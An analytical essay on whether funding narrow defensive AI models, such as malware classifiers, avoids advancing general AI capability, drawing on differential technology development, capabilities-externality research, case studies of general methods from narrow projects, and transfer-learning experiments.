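# Does funding narrow AI models for defence avoid advancing general AI capability?

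## What the test asks and where it comes from

The narrowness test is a rule of thumb for choosing which defensive uses of artificial intelligence to fund. It appeals to people who want AI to protect computers, hospitals and laboratories but don't want general AI to arrive any sooner. Under the test, a defensive project counts as capability-neutral if it relies on a narrow model, one that performs a single task or a small family of tasks. A capability-neutral project leaves the general capability of AI systems at the level it would have reached anyway. General capability means skills that are useful for many unrelated tasks, such as reasoning, planning, coding and following instructions. The clearest candidates for capability-neutral projects are programs that classify malware, screen protein sequences or flag anomalies in data.

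Suppose a foundation has to decide whether to pay for a malware classifier, a program that reads a file and estimates how likely the file is to be malicious. The trustees fear that general AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe. If the classifier stops attacks and does nothing more, they should fund it. If the work also helps someone to build a stronger general model, the grant could add to the danger that worries them. They cannot foresee every use that other people will make of the work, so they look for something they can check today, and it is easy to check that the classifier does one job. From there the reasoning runs as follows:

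1. The tool does one task. It sorts files into malicious and harmless, and it cannot hold a conversation or write a program.
2. Training a model for one task gives it no broad skill.
3. The developers build nothing general on the way, whether a model, a dataset or a method.
4. So general capability stays where it would have been without the grant.

The trustees can confirm from the finished program only that it does one task. They would need evidence about how models learn to tell whether training for one task gives broad skill. They would also need to know the project's history to tell whether the developers built anything general along the way, since the finished program may show no trace of it. The conclusion is even harder to confirm, because it compares what happens with the grant to what would happen without it.

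Even if funding a narrow defence model does not advance general AI capability, that would not make the model harmless. For example, a malware author can repeatedly test new code against a classifier until some of it gets through, without using general AI.

### Getting protection to arrive first

The foundation's dilemma comes out of a strategy called differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that protection arrives first. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conjecture that as long as research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some technology could give them. On that view, a ban mostly delays a technology. But the order in which technologies arrive isn't fixed, and Sandberg thinks it can matter a great deal. He sees no strong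 reason why people had to invent vaccines after long sea voyages began, and inventing them first would have spared the New World massive pandemics. A protective technology can modify a dangerous one, replace it, or defend against it from outside. A malware classifier defends from outside, making attackers' tools less effective without taking them away. Sandberg credits the concept to Bostrom's 2014 book, although AI safety researchers also cite Bostrom's earlier paper, *Existential Risks* (2002).

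Sandberg expects the strategy to work best for technologies with mainly direct effects that people can judge in advance. He expects it to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and often mix good with bad. This is much of the appeal of narrow tools, since a funder can judge the effects of a malware classifier but nobody can do the same for a general model. Sandberg also notes that a protective project needs only one willing funder, so it can go ahead even if all the others misjudge it. For the same reason, he warns, one actor who wrongly thinks a harmful step with a risky technology is safe can impose the results on everyone. A funder who relies on a faulty test risks making that mistake.

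Defensive acceleration is a more political version of the same strategy. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, calls his version d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (*d/acc*, 2025). He wants defences against disease, physical attack, hacking and misinformation that do not give more power to a central authority. For AI, he prefers tools to highly autonomous agents, which is close to the older "Tool AI" proposal. The objection he found most compelling came from the AI safety community. These critics argued that if general AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, speeding up good technology is not enough and somebody must also slow down harmful technology. Anyone who accepts this has a particular reason to care whether the narrowness test works, because a defensive grant that brought general AI forward by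 even a few months would shorten the little time left.

### How a model acquires a skill

Whether the test works depends on how people make models. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers inside it, called weights. The input to a malware classifier might be the bytes of a file, and the output a number between 0 and 1. Training is the process that sets the weights. Developers collect files that they already know to be malicious or harmless, run them through the model, and measure how far the answers fall from the truth with a formula called the loss. For each weight, calculus gives the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss. The training program then moves every weight a little in that direction:

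new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. After a great many steps the weights hold whatever regularities in the files help to tell the two kinds apart, and anyone who copies the weights and the code that runs them has copied the skill. (Some classifiers use decision trees instead, which store what they learn as a branching series of questions. Developers fit those to labelled examples too.)

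A model trained from scratch starts with random weights and can do nothing useful at first. Its abilities come from its design and the examples its developers choose. A foundation model also starts this way, but its developers train it on broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. A language model, for example, may train on a large part of the public internet, usually by predicting the next piece of text. Predicting text well across law, cookery and computer code takes many different skills, so one such model can serve as the starting point for many uses. Developers can use the same method on a single kind of data, such as protein sequences or time series. The resulting domain foundation model serves many tasks within its field but has no general language or reasoning skill.

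Fine-tuning starts from an already trained model, the base model, and continues training it on a smaller set of data for a particular purpose. The arithmetic is the same as before; only the starting weights differ. The team applying to the foundation could train a new classifier on a large collection of labelled files, or it could take a language model that already reads computer code and fine-tune it on a smaller collection. The two classifiers might give the same answers on the same files, but they would have different lineages. A tool's lineage is the chain of base models, data and methods used to make it. Fine-tuning alters a copy, so the base model that everyone else uses stays the same unless its owner uses something from the project to update it.

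Transfer is a change in performance on one task caused by training on another. The claim that training for one task gives no broad skill is therefore a claim that transfer from that task to unrelated ones is close to zero.

### Where the reasoning comes from

The test's vocabulary comes from *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, and from a research paper published the same year on some of the same topics. Dan Hendrycks, then a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote both. They are mainly about research on making AI systems themselves safe, and the risk that this research also makes the systems more capable.

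The series counts many abilities as general, including reasoning, planning, research, carrying out clear instructions, prediction, classification and data compression. It also includes efficiency and scalability, which have more to do with how models are built than with what they do for users. It excludes specialised capabilities for downstream applications, such as climate modelling, and a malware classifier looks much like climate modelling in this respect. But classification and efficiency are on the list, so if building a malware detector led to a better or more efficient way to classify things of any kind, that method would seem to count as general even though the detector itself does not.

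Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, give a shorter definition. General capability relates to a model's accuracy on typical tasks, its decisions over a sequence of steps in typical environments, and its reasoning on typical problems. They then describe a researcher who wants to improve model A on some measure of safety. The result could be model B, which is safer by that measure but no more capable, or model C, which is both safer by that measure and more capable in general. They call C's gain in general capability a capabilities externality, meaning a side effect of work with another aim. They do not regard capability as bad in itself, but more capable models can help or harm safety, so nobody can say with confidence that C leaves the world better off.

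Hendrycks comes closest to the narrowness test in the series when he chooses the more limited of two goals. In the fifth post he recommends work on honesty, which means getting a model to assert only what it holds to be true, over work on truthfulness, which also requires the model to be right. Making a model right about more things makes it more capable in general, and he says he chose the narrower concept to avoid that. Similarly, he wants work on automated moral philosophy to aim for a system that surpasses people at moral philosophy but not at research in general, and he advises building it from existing capabilities. He concedes that poorly directed work on it could still have large externalities.

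In the same post's entry on cyberdefence, Hendrycks favours "detectors and not automated pentesters" (a pentester breaks into a system with the owner's permission to find its weak points). His stated reason is that he wants research that is clearly defensive and that attackers cannot easily repurpose, not that he prefers narrow tools to general ones. He spends one sentence on side effects, saying that much of the work is engineering and does not influence upstream models, the general models on which others build. He does think that better upstream models could strengthen cyberdefence, because models that reason better and handle longer sequences could become better at analysing code and large assembly files (programs written out as elementary machine instructions).

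This judgement supports the trustees only weakly, because it covers "much of" the work rather than all of it and Hendrycks offers no measurement for it. His heading also covers more than classifiers. The current research he lists includes systems that find and patch software vulnerabilities at scale, and a system that repairs programs plainly needs more coding skill than one that sorts files.

Hendrycks and Mazeika ask for firmer evidence from research that claims to improve safety. They want researchers to measure both how far a method advances its safety goal and how it affects things that correlate with general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, or scores in Atari games. The narrowness test replaces the second measurement with an inspection of the tool, which costs far less and which a trustee with no technical training can carry out.

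Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, discusses a more closely related question in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), namely whether speeding up a beneficial application could also speed up AI in general. Some applications, such as automated negotiation tools, seem "peripheral to core AI progress". These could bring advanced AI nearer only by adding to hype and investment, and they might delay it by drawing talented people away from other AI work, so Forethought expects the net effect to be very small. Other applications could speed up AI more, for instance if automating research in one field helps to automate it in another. A funder then has to weigh the benefit of having the application early against the time lost before advanced AI arrives. A peripheral application is distant from AI research but need not be narrow, since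 a negotiation tool might well run on a general language model.

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* calls for "narrow superintelligence" in helpful fields before more general or more dangerous systems exist. Governments could encourage it with grants, prizes and advance promises to buy. The paper's precedents are chess and Go, which are weak precedents for the fields it proposes, including forecasting, policy analysis and ethical deliberation. Chess has fixed rules and a small board, whereas policy analysis draws on almost anything a person might know, and a system probably could not master it without the kind of reasoning that makes a model general. Hendrycks notes a similar worry about forecasting, that side effects on general capability may be harder to avoid if prediction is the essence of intelligence.

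No funder appears to have stated the narrowness test explicitly. The closest published calls use other criteria. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes work that aims primarily to make AI agents more capable and lacks a clear safety motivation, so its criterion is the work's purpose. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* for security technologies encourages the use of AI to automate defence and keep pace with AI-supported attack, and a general coding agent could serve that aim as well as a classifier could. The four steps are therefore a reconstruction of reasoning that the 2022 definition invites.

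### Three meanings of "narrow"

The inference depends on the word "narrow", which can describe a tool's use, its training data or its lineage. A tool is narrow in use if it does one job once deployed. It is narrow in training data if its training examples cover one subject, such as executable files. It is narrow in lineage if it does not derive, directly or indirectly, from a general model. A malware classifier trained from scratch on labelled files is normally narrow in all three ways, which may be why people seldom separate them.

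Anomaly detection shows how a tool can be narrow in use but not in lineage. A hospital, for example, might want an alarm for microscope images that show an organism unlike any on record. According to Hendrycks, most research in this area tries to get better anomaly scores from a fixed model that has already been trained. One simple method raises the alarm when an image-recognition model has low confidence in its best guess. The resulting detector has a single job, but the model underneath may have learned from millions of pictures of every sort of object.

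Hendrycks nonetheless concludes that such work largely avoids capabilities externalities, because it leaves the existing general model unchanged. If the researchers had also tried to improve the model, the answer could have been different, since more accurate image models also tend to be better at spotting anomalies. Building on a general model therefore does not show that a project has raised general capability, but it does mean that the trustees have to ask whether the team improved that model or only used it. They cannot tell from the detector's narrow purpose.

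Descriptions of training data can mislead in a similar way. A team that fine-tunes a language model only on malware can truthfully call its data narrow, even though the base model had already learned from much of the internet. The claim that the tool has no broad skill would then be false from the start, whatever fine-tuning added or removed.

A model's lineage also includes any models later built from it. Forethought warns that third parties might turn permitted models into prohibited ones by fine-tuning them. A small classifier trained from scratch on executable files would be of little use for this, but a language model adapted to malware analysis might be much more useful if its developers released the weights.

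## Arguments about whether a narrow project can leave general capability alone

Running a malware classifier on a hospital's servers does not improve anyone's language model. The project behind it directly advances general capability only if people who build general models use something from it, such as the classifier's weights, a method its developers invented, or the data and benchmarks they put together. The project can also help general AI indirectly, by training people who later join general AI companies, producing software that others build on, or adding to demand for AI. These indirect effects are real, though hard to trace to one grant.

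### Weights, methods and data

A developer of general models could train the tool's weights further, or train a general model to copy the tool's outputs (distillation). Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, list open weights, easy fine-tuning and distillation among the factors that let people adapt an AI system beyond its original purpose. A language model that copied the outputs of a classifier trained from scratch would learn only to guess one number per file, whereas a language model fine-tuned on malware can write explanations and code that others could use as training data. Experiments are needed to show whether fine-tuning made that model any better at unrelated tasks.

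Methods spread to other uses more easily than weights do, because anyone who reads about a method can try it on different data. A method might be an architecture (the arrangement of calculations inside a model), a learning algorithm, or a way to save memory during training. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) look for ways to speed up chosen AI applications ahead of the rest. They cover almost every major input to an application, mainly leaving out learning algorithms and, in most cases, architectures, which they consider too general to favour one application over another. This should worry a funder who wants a grant to benefit only malware detection, because a method that helps a model read very long files may also help other models read very long documents.

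Data and benchmarks are harder to judge. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way to score the answers. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that good datasets and benchmarks make research goals concrete and draw large communities to work on them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that a model can learn automatically from a score, as Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo did by playing against itself. They concede in a footnote that training a model to do well on one task's metric can also make it better at other tasks. They would choose metrics with less of this spillover, but they think a project can still favour the intended task even if some spillover occurs.

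How much spills over probably depends on what the training data contain. A model trained on a million files labelled "malicious" or "harmless" would learn little except how to tell them apart. A language model trained instead on notes in which expert analysts reason step by step about what each program does might get better at reasoning about code of all kinds. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest collecting something similar, researchers' working notes and conversations, to help automate a chosen field of research. Either dataset could be used to train a tool that only flags malware, so the trustees couldn't tell which had been used by looking at what the tool does.

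For all three routes, the trustees also need to know what general developers would have had without the project. If another laboratory would have published the same method three months later, the project brought it forward by at most three months.

### Contribution and dependence

A tool contributes to general AI if building it makes general AI more advanced. It depends on general AI if it gets better only when general AI does. A tool can have either property without the other, but they are easy to confuse because a tool built on a famous language model seems to have both.

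A hospital could write instructions for a commercial language model so that it sorts security alerts by urgency. If the vendor learns nothing from the hospital and keeps selling everyone the same model, the alert sorter contributes nothing to general AI through its weights, methods or data. It still depends almost completely on general AI, because it hardly improves unless the vendor releases a better model. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend this type of work, which they call scaffolding, meaning software around a trained model that helps it do a particular job. They accept that the next generation of models may make the scaffolding obsolete, but think it can still be worth the money if it helps during a critical period.

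A narrow model can contribute to general AI without depending on it. For example, the developers of a malware classifier trained from scratch might invent a new architecture to handle long files. The classifier would work just as well if progress in general AI stopped, but a company that trains language models could read the developers' paper and adopt the architecture. A classifier trained from scratch with a standard architecture would probably neither depend on general AI nor contribute to it. A fine-tuned language model depends on general AI, and could also contribute to it if the vendor of the base model added the analysts' notes used in the fine-tuning to the training data for its next general model.

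The narrowness test concerns whether a project contributes to general capability. Whether a project depends on general capability matters to the trustees for a different reason, because they want protection to arrive before the danger. A defensive tool that improves only when general models do cannot get ahead of them. Anomaly detection depends partly on general capability. More accurate image models tend to be better at it, but Hendrycks estimates in his 2022 series that even a model with perfect accuracy would score only about 88% at spotting anomalies, where guessing scores 50%. Better general models would therefore improve anomaly detection up to a point, after which progress would require research on detection itself.

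### The case for the test

Hendrycks gives the best reason to want a simple rule, although his rule is to avoid capabilities externalities and he says nothing about narrow models. In an online exchange with another researcher, he agreed that the real goal is to improve safety relative to capability. But he thought people should not weigh the two afresh for every project, because the effects are uncertain, the rewards for making models superhuman are large, competitors add pressure, and people are good at persuading themselves that what they want to do is right. He therefore wants safety researchers to aim for as few externalities as possible. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that the safety field loses little by doing this, because plenty of other people are already advancing general capability and safety researchers can use the results later.

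The same reasoning supports a narrowness test. Trustees who can fund general work whenever its benefits look large enough may end up deciding that they always do. It is much harder to argue with a test of whether a tool does one job. But Hendrycks wants researchers to show by measurement that their work avoids advancing general capability, and he says that what counts as safety research should depend on the results. If research on adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them) turned out to be the best way to raise accuracy on ImageNet, he would want safety researchers to leave it to others. A rule based on the tool's purpose would not exclude that research, whatever the results were.

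The older idea of "tool AI", which Buterin's preference for tools resembles, endorses narrow systems more directly. The physicist Anthony Aguirre sets out a recent version in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. He thinks the danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once, and he wants society to refuse to build them. Systems with only one of these features worry him least, and he includes AlphaGo among them because it is capable but narrow and easy to control. He considers systems with two of the features more useful and more dangerous, and thinks they would take a lot of managing. He believes people could get nearly everything they want from AI without combining all three, since biologists and chemists with powerful tools can do the research themselves. Some of the most capable systems are already narrow and took relatively little computation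 to train. By his figures, the protein-structure program AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train the language model GPT-4.

I think Aguirre's argument shows less about the test than it seems to.

He asks which finished systems are safe to have, whereas the trustees are asking what else the work of building them might lead to. He also assumes that governments will block the dangerous combination by other means, including limits on computing power. Such restrictions would reduce the damage if a general method leaked out of a malware project, because nobody could legally use it to build what he fears, but the trustees can't rely on governments to impose them.

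Aguirre concedes in his notes that pushing hard on any one of his three features tends to raise the others, which makes it harder to keep a narrow system narrow. He also observes that driving is nominally a narrow task that fairly small AI systems can do fairly reliably, but that making one reliable enough for public roads takes extensive knowledge of the world. Some defensive tasks may be similar. A program could catch most malware by recognising familiar patterns, but catching the cleverest attacks might require something closer to an understanding of what software is for.

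Forethought argues that peripheral applications barely affect when advanced AI arrives, and this argument would cover most malware classifiers. For other applications, a funder has to weigh the benefits against losing time before advanced AI arrives. Forethought expects some of these to be worth speeding up on almost any view of how bad faster AI progress would be. It also expects the harm from going without them to grow as AI takes over more of the world's important work.

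The benefit in that comparison varies a lot between tools. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt guess that a funder might speed up an obviously profitable application by only a few weeks or months, because companies will build it anyway, but a neglected one by many months or even years. Malware detection is probably one of the profitable applications, since businesses already pay for it. Monitoring for pandemic pathogens, which they list among the promising applications, has fewer paying customers. A small side effect on general AI would therefore be easier to justify for pathogen monitoring than for another malware classifier, even if both tools were equally narrow.

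### Whether commercial value counts

The researcher in the exchange with Hendrycks, who had done early work on training models from human feedback, thought Hendrycks was drawing the boundary in the wrong place. Companies avoid using AI in many products because it is unreliable or confidently says false things. Research that fixes these problems makes AI products more valuable, which the researcher considered a capabilities externality whether or not it improves a model's reasoning or planning.

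Hendrycks replied that he did not equate general capability with commercial value. He agreed that companies are more likely to deploy a system they regard as safe, and that this could bring the dangers of advanced AI closer, but he considered the effect very small compared with that of working on capability directly. He added that the same objection would apply to talking about the dangers of AI, which also draws attention and perhaps investment to AI, and he did not think that was a reason to keep quiet. He preferred to count only effects on general capability, because researchers can measure those and they matter most to how AI develops.

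An argument he made earlier in the same exchange weakens his position. He blamed an alignment team's work on InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, for making ChatGPT arrive much sooner and so causing billions of dollars to flow into general AI. He could answer that InstructGPT would count either way, because following instructions is on his list of general capabilities. But his argument was about commercial value, since the harm he described came through money and competition. The critic blamed the way OpenAI released ChatGPT, free and to everyone, and thought the company could have done the research without the publicity.

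The critic thought safety researchers already worried too much about externalities. He proposed judging a project by its safety progress minus X times the amount by which it speeds up AI, where X reflects how much the speed-up matters. He compared a project that yields ten units of safety and one of capability with a project that yields one unit of safety and none of capability. The first scores 10 − X and the second scores 1, so the first is better whenever X is below 9. A rule against all externalities would allow only the second, whatever the value of X.

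He also roughly estimated that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them considered externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He had no data for this, and another participant disagreed, arguing that people concerned with safety had produced some of the field's most valuable ideas, including training from human feedback. If the estimate is anywhere near right, one defensive grant would usually have a tiny effect on overall progress.

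For the trustees, the commercial objection is strongest when the tool runs on someone else's general model. A hospital that pays for a language model to sort its alerts is paying a general AI company, whereas money spent on a classifier trained from scratch mostly goes to a security firm.

### General methods from narrow projects

Two of the most influential AI models would have passed the narrowness test, because each did a single job. AlexNet, built at the University of Toronto in 2012, sorted photographs into a thousand categories. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, translated sentences from one language to another. Their methods mattered much more than the finished programs. AlexNet's success led much of the field to conclude that large neural networks trained on graphics chips could beat the alternatives, and the Transformer became the standard architecture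 for language models.

Neither was a defence project. One case closer to what the trustees might fund comes from malware detection. In *Recasting Self-Attention with Holographic Reduced Representations*, Alam, Raff and colleagues (2023) wanted to use a Transformer on the raw bytes of computer programs, but the length of the files was an obstacle. A Transformer relies on self-attention. Roughly, for every position in a sequence, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares each query with every key, and uses the strength of the matches to take a weighted average of the values. A sequence with T positions therefore needs T × T comparisons. A file of 131,072 bytes, which is small for a program, needs about 17 billion comparisons in each layer, and doubling its length quadruples that number.

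Their model, the Hrrformer, avoids comparing every pair. It first binds each key to its value with an operation, written here as ⊛, that combines two lists of numbers into one of the same length. It then adds all the results together:

β = k₁ ⊛ v₁ + k₂ ⊛ v₂ + … + k_T ⊛ v_T

The single list β now holds an approximate record of the whole file. To look something up, the model uses the query to approximately reverse the binding operation, which gives a noisy version of the value that goes with the matching key. It compares this with the true values to produce scores, and a standard step called softmax turns the scores into weights and removes most of the noise. The amount of computation now grows roughly in proportion to the length of the file.

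A problem in malware detection led Alam and colleagues to develop the Hrrformer, a method that also worked on tasks unrelated to malware. They tested it on EMBER, a public malware dataset with 600,000 labelled training files, at lengths from 256 to 131,072 bytes. Most rival models ran out of memory or time as the files got longer, and the Hrrformer had the best accuracy. The team also ran it on the Long Range Arena, a general benchmark for long-sequence models. It came close to the best accuracy there, beat the original Transformer on every task, and trained up to 280 times faster.

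This shows that a defence project can produce a general method, but it doesn't show that the method changed general AI. The Long Range Arena is a set of fairly small tests, and a method that does well on it may not improve a large language model. Alam and colleagues also describe many earlier attempts to reduce the computation attention needs, most of which gave up some accuracy for speed or memory. General developers had their own reasons to want models that handle longer sequences, and they had many other ideas to try, so without the malware work they would have lost one candidate out of many.

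There is even some evidence that methods transfer poorly between malware detection and other fields. The two models with the best previous results on the Long Range Arena did considerably worse than the Hrrformer on EMBER, and Alam and colleagues note that good practice from image and language research often fails on malware. However, they tested methods from other fields on malware, while the trustees are worried that methods developed for malware detection will be used elsewhere.

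Evo 2 is a foundation model for genomes, trained to predict DNA one letter at a time. Its architecture, StripedHyena 2, replaces most of the attention in a Transformer with convolutions, which slide a small set of weights along the sequence and combine the values they cover. Some convolutions cover about seven letters, some over a hundred, and some the entire sequence. In *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale*, Ku, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) present this as an architecture for language models, with Evo 2 as their motivating example. They released the training software for anyone to use.

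They report that at 40 billion weights the architecture trains 1.2 to 2.9 times faster than a well-optimised Transformer. They also compared the perplexity of designs with 7 billion weights after training on 400 billion letters of DNA. Perplexity is roughly the number of options a model has left to choose between. Random guessing among DNA's four letters would score 4, a model that used only attention scored 3.09, and the best mixture scored 2.83.

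The speed result matters more for general AI than the perplexity result. Processing time depends mainly on the size of the model and the length of the sequence, so the saving should be much the same for English as for DNA. The gain in accuracy might not carry over at all, because English has a different structure and language models usually read text in chunks larger than single letters. Ku and colleagues advise developers to retest the arrangement of layers for any new kind of data. Later researchers have taken up the idea, but the example cited here is also in genomics. *Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026) describes billion-weight models trained on DNA, some pure Transformers and some with a mixture of layers inspired by Evo 2.

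StripedHyena 2 descends from an architecture called Hyena, and researchers had already used earlier mixtures of convolution and attention in large language models. The method went from general research into genomics, where the team improved it and then offered the result to general researchers.

### How much these cases prove

All of these examples come from looking for narrow projects that produced general methods. Nobody looks in the same way for projects that didn't, and there must be far more of them. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied on custom chips and a scoring system tuned for chess, and it is hard to find much of either in a modern language model. Forethought mentions earlier generations of translation software, which deep learning made obsolete. Malware researchers have tried converting a program's bytes into an image and classifying the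 image, a technique with no obvious use to a language-model developer.

The cases therefore disprove the strict version of the test. A narrow model can come from a project that advances general AI, so narrowness alone doesn't guarantee that a project is capability-neutral. But the cases provide almost no evidence of how often this happens. To estimate that, somebody would have to count how many of the narrow projects funded in some period, including the forgotten ones, led to methods that general developers adopted. The rate may be low even for research that aims at better architectures. Ku and colleagues write that, apart from a short list of familiar techniques, "remarkably few proposals" have brought consistent gains at scale.

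Even if narrow projects rarely advance general AI, the rate might still be too high. Suppose, for illustration, that 999 out of 1,000 narrow projects don't advance general AI at all, but the other one produces something as important as the Transformer. A trustee who relied on the test would be right 99.9% of the time, but the one mistake could matter more than all the correct decisions combined.

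AlexNet, the Transformer, the Hrrformer and StripedHyena 2 are exceptions that all came from teams looking for better ways to build models, and the teams all published what they found. A team that trains a standard architecture on a new collection of malware is not doing that, even if its classifier has the same purpose as the Hrrformer. The trustees could therefore ask an applicant whether the grant would pay for a new architecture or training method, and whether the team intends to publish it. Forethought warns that this distinction can become less clear over time, because an application of one generation of technology sometimes becomes the foundation for the next. The answers would still be a better guide than the narrowness of the tool to whether the project's methods could advance general capability.

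### Capability-neutral tools can still do harm

A project could pass every check on its weights, methods and data and still be dangerous. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues showed that a model that predicts toxicity, which drug developers use to avoid harmful compounds, could instead identify potential chemical weapons. The model did not need to reason, plan or write code to do this, and the result did not require any advance in general AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika include machine learning for drug discovery when they discuss how people could turn AI into weapons.

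Corsi and colleagues explain such cases by separating the breadth of a system's abilities from their depth. A large language model has breadth because it can work on many subjects, while AlphaFold has depth because it predicts protein structures extremely well and does little else. They argue that depth alone is enough to make a system useful both for finding new treatments and for designing harmful biological agents. The narrowness test measures only breadth. Aguirre similarly concedes that Tool AI is not safe just because it is a tool, and compares it to a chainsaw.

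The precautions against the two dangers also differ. To stop misuse, the developers of a toxicity predictor might restrict who can run it, although Corsi and colleagues point out that this also keeps some defenders from using it. Restricting access would not stop a new training method from spreading if the developers had already described it in a paper.

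## Experiments on models trained from scratch for one task

The trustees assume that training a model for one task gives it no broad skill. Researchers can test this by training a model on task A, then on task B, and comparing it with an identical model that started task B from random weights. Transfer is positive if the first model learns task B faster or ends up better at it, zero if the two do equally well, and negative if the first model does worse.

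*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in round numbers. A language model trained on text from random weights takes 10,000 steps to reach a certain loss. Another model first trains for 500 steps on strings of brackets, then takes only 6,000 steps on text to reach the same loss. Its total is 6,500 steps, a saving of 35%, and each step on brackets replaces eight on text. If the second model had taken 9,800 steps on text, transfer from brackets to text would still have been positive, but the total would have been 10,300 steps, more than training on text alone. If it had taken 11,000 steps on text, transfer would have been negative.

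A company planning its next language model has to count the 500 steps, because it could use the same computing time to train on text. The trustees shouldn't count them, because their grant would already have paid to train the classifier. A company that reused the classifier's weights would get the first stage of training free, so any saving on text would be a gain.

For a fair comparison, researchers also train control models on random or shuffled data. Almost any training changes the overall size of a model's weights, which can make later learning easier even if the model has learned nothing useful. Researchers should also repeat each run with different random seeds, because chance differences in the starting weights and data order can produce or hide a gain.

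### Why a finished classifier can do only its own job

A malware classifier takes in a file and returns only the probability that the file is malware, so nobody can use it to plan a journey or translate a letter. If the file contained an English essay, the classifier would still return only that probability. Calling it bad at reasoning makes little sense, because nobody could give it a reasoning test.

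Most of this limitation comes from the network's first and last layers. In a model that reads text or bytes, the first layer is usually an embedding table, which turns each symbol into a list of numbers. The last layer turns the final list of numbers into an answer. The layers between them handle only lists of numbers, whatever the symbols meant. A developer can therefore replace the first layer with an embedding table for English and the last with a layer that predicts the next word, then train the resulting model on text.

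Nomura (2026), in *Listen and Chant Before You Read*, moved the inner layers of small music models into language models. The new models couldn't use English at first, and their perplexity started at around 50,000, roughly what random guessing would give with a vocabulary of that size. The inherited layers then helped them learn faster. The largest model had only about 400,000 weights, so the size of the benefit is weak evidence of how much modern language models would gain.

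Reuse also requires compatible parts. A classifier made of decision trees has no such layers to reuse, and the layers of a small network won't fit directly into a much wider one.

### Games and generalist agents

DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method for chess, shogi and Go, but its developers trained a separate set of weights for each game. The weights that played chess at a superhuman level could not play Go. This is good evidence that a finished game-playing program has a narrow skill, but it doesn't show whether what a program learns from one game helps it learn another. To measure that, the developers would have had to start a Go program from the inner layers of the chess program and compare it with one that started from random weights.

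In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) got around the problem of fixed formats by converting text, images and actions into one sequence of tokens, the small units that a Transformer processes. They trained a single network, Gato, on 604 tasks, and the same weights could play Atari games, caption images, chat and control a robot arm.

Gato's developers trained it on all of its tasks. Its range therefore does not show that learning one task helped with another, since one network can hold many unrelated skills. Gato's robot skills were also limited, according to *RoboCat* (2023), which describes a later agent for robotic manipulation. RoboCat could adapt to a new task from 100 to 1,000 demonstrations, and its developers report that it transferred better between tasks after further training on data it had generated itself. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied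 Agents* (2024) describes an agent that matched or beat some specialist systems, but its developers built it from a general model of language and images. Each later agent was either trained on a wide range of tasks or built from a general model, unlike a malware classifier trained from scratch.

### Training on music and code before language

One study that counts against the trustees' assumption is *Learning Music Helps You Read* (Papadimitriou and Jurafsky, 2020). It used LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time while updating a running memory. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky trained some on classical piano performances, written out as sequences of symbols, and others on Java code with the comments removed. They then froze the inner layers and trained only the embeddings on Spanish.

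LSTMs first trained on random Spanish words, drawn with their normal frequencies, averaged a perplexity of 493 on real Spanish over five runs. Training first on music instead lowered the average to 256, and training first on Java lowered it to 139, even though the networks trained on random words had seen more data. Since the music shared no vocabulary with Spanish, the LSTMs trained on it must have learned something reusable about how items in a sequence depend on one another.

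Papadimitriou and Jurafsky also tried two artificial languages made of matching pairs of symbols. The pairs nested inside each other in one language, like brackets in algebra, and could cross in the other. Nested pairs gave a perplexity of 171, and crossing pairs worked equally well, so nesting was not essential.

Freezing the inner layers is a good way to test whether they contain anything reusable, but nobody would build a language model that way. It also makes it easy for an LSTM trained on music to beat one trained on noise, because the noise-trained LSTM can't relearn anything except its embeddings. The perplexities therefore don't measure how much less text a developer could use by training on music first.

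Chiang and Lee (2020), in *Pre-Training a Language Model Without Human Language*, let every weight keep changing and got a weaker result for code. They trained Transformers with about 110 million weights to fill in missing symbols, then fine-tuned them on eight English tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Models without the first stage scored 0.54 on average, and models first trained on English scored 0.72. Training first on Java gave 0.56, slightly worse than the 0.58 from random tokens, while an artificial language with nested pairs gave about 0.66. The benefit seems to come from a particular kind of structure, which real data from another field may or may not provide in a form the model can use.

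### Formal languages and procedural data

Later researchers have mostly used data that a short program can generate. They call the first stage pre-pretraining, because the main stage of training on text is already called pretraining. Some of the data come from formal languages, which are sets of strings that obey exact rules, such as that every opening bracket must later be closed. Other data come from procedures such as sorting a list.

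Hu and colleagues trained a Transformer with a billion weights on 1.63 billion tokens of text. A second model, trained first on about 30 million tokens of brackets, reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer. They ran most of their controls on models with 160 million weights. Training first on random strings made later learning worse, as did training first on a language in which the second half of each string copied the first. Data that matched the short-range statistics of the bracket data, but didn't follow its rule, helped less than the bracket data did.

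Hu and colleagues also studied the models' attention heads, the components that carry out self-attention. They found the half of the heads that mattered most for brackets, trained the model on text, and then disabled the other half. The model did better than when they kept a random half, which suggests that it was still using what it had learned from brackets.

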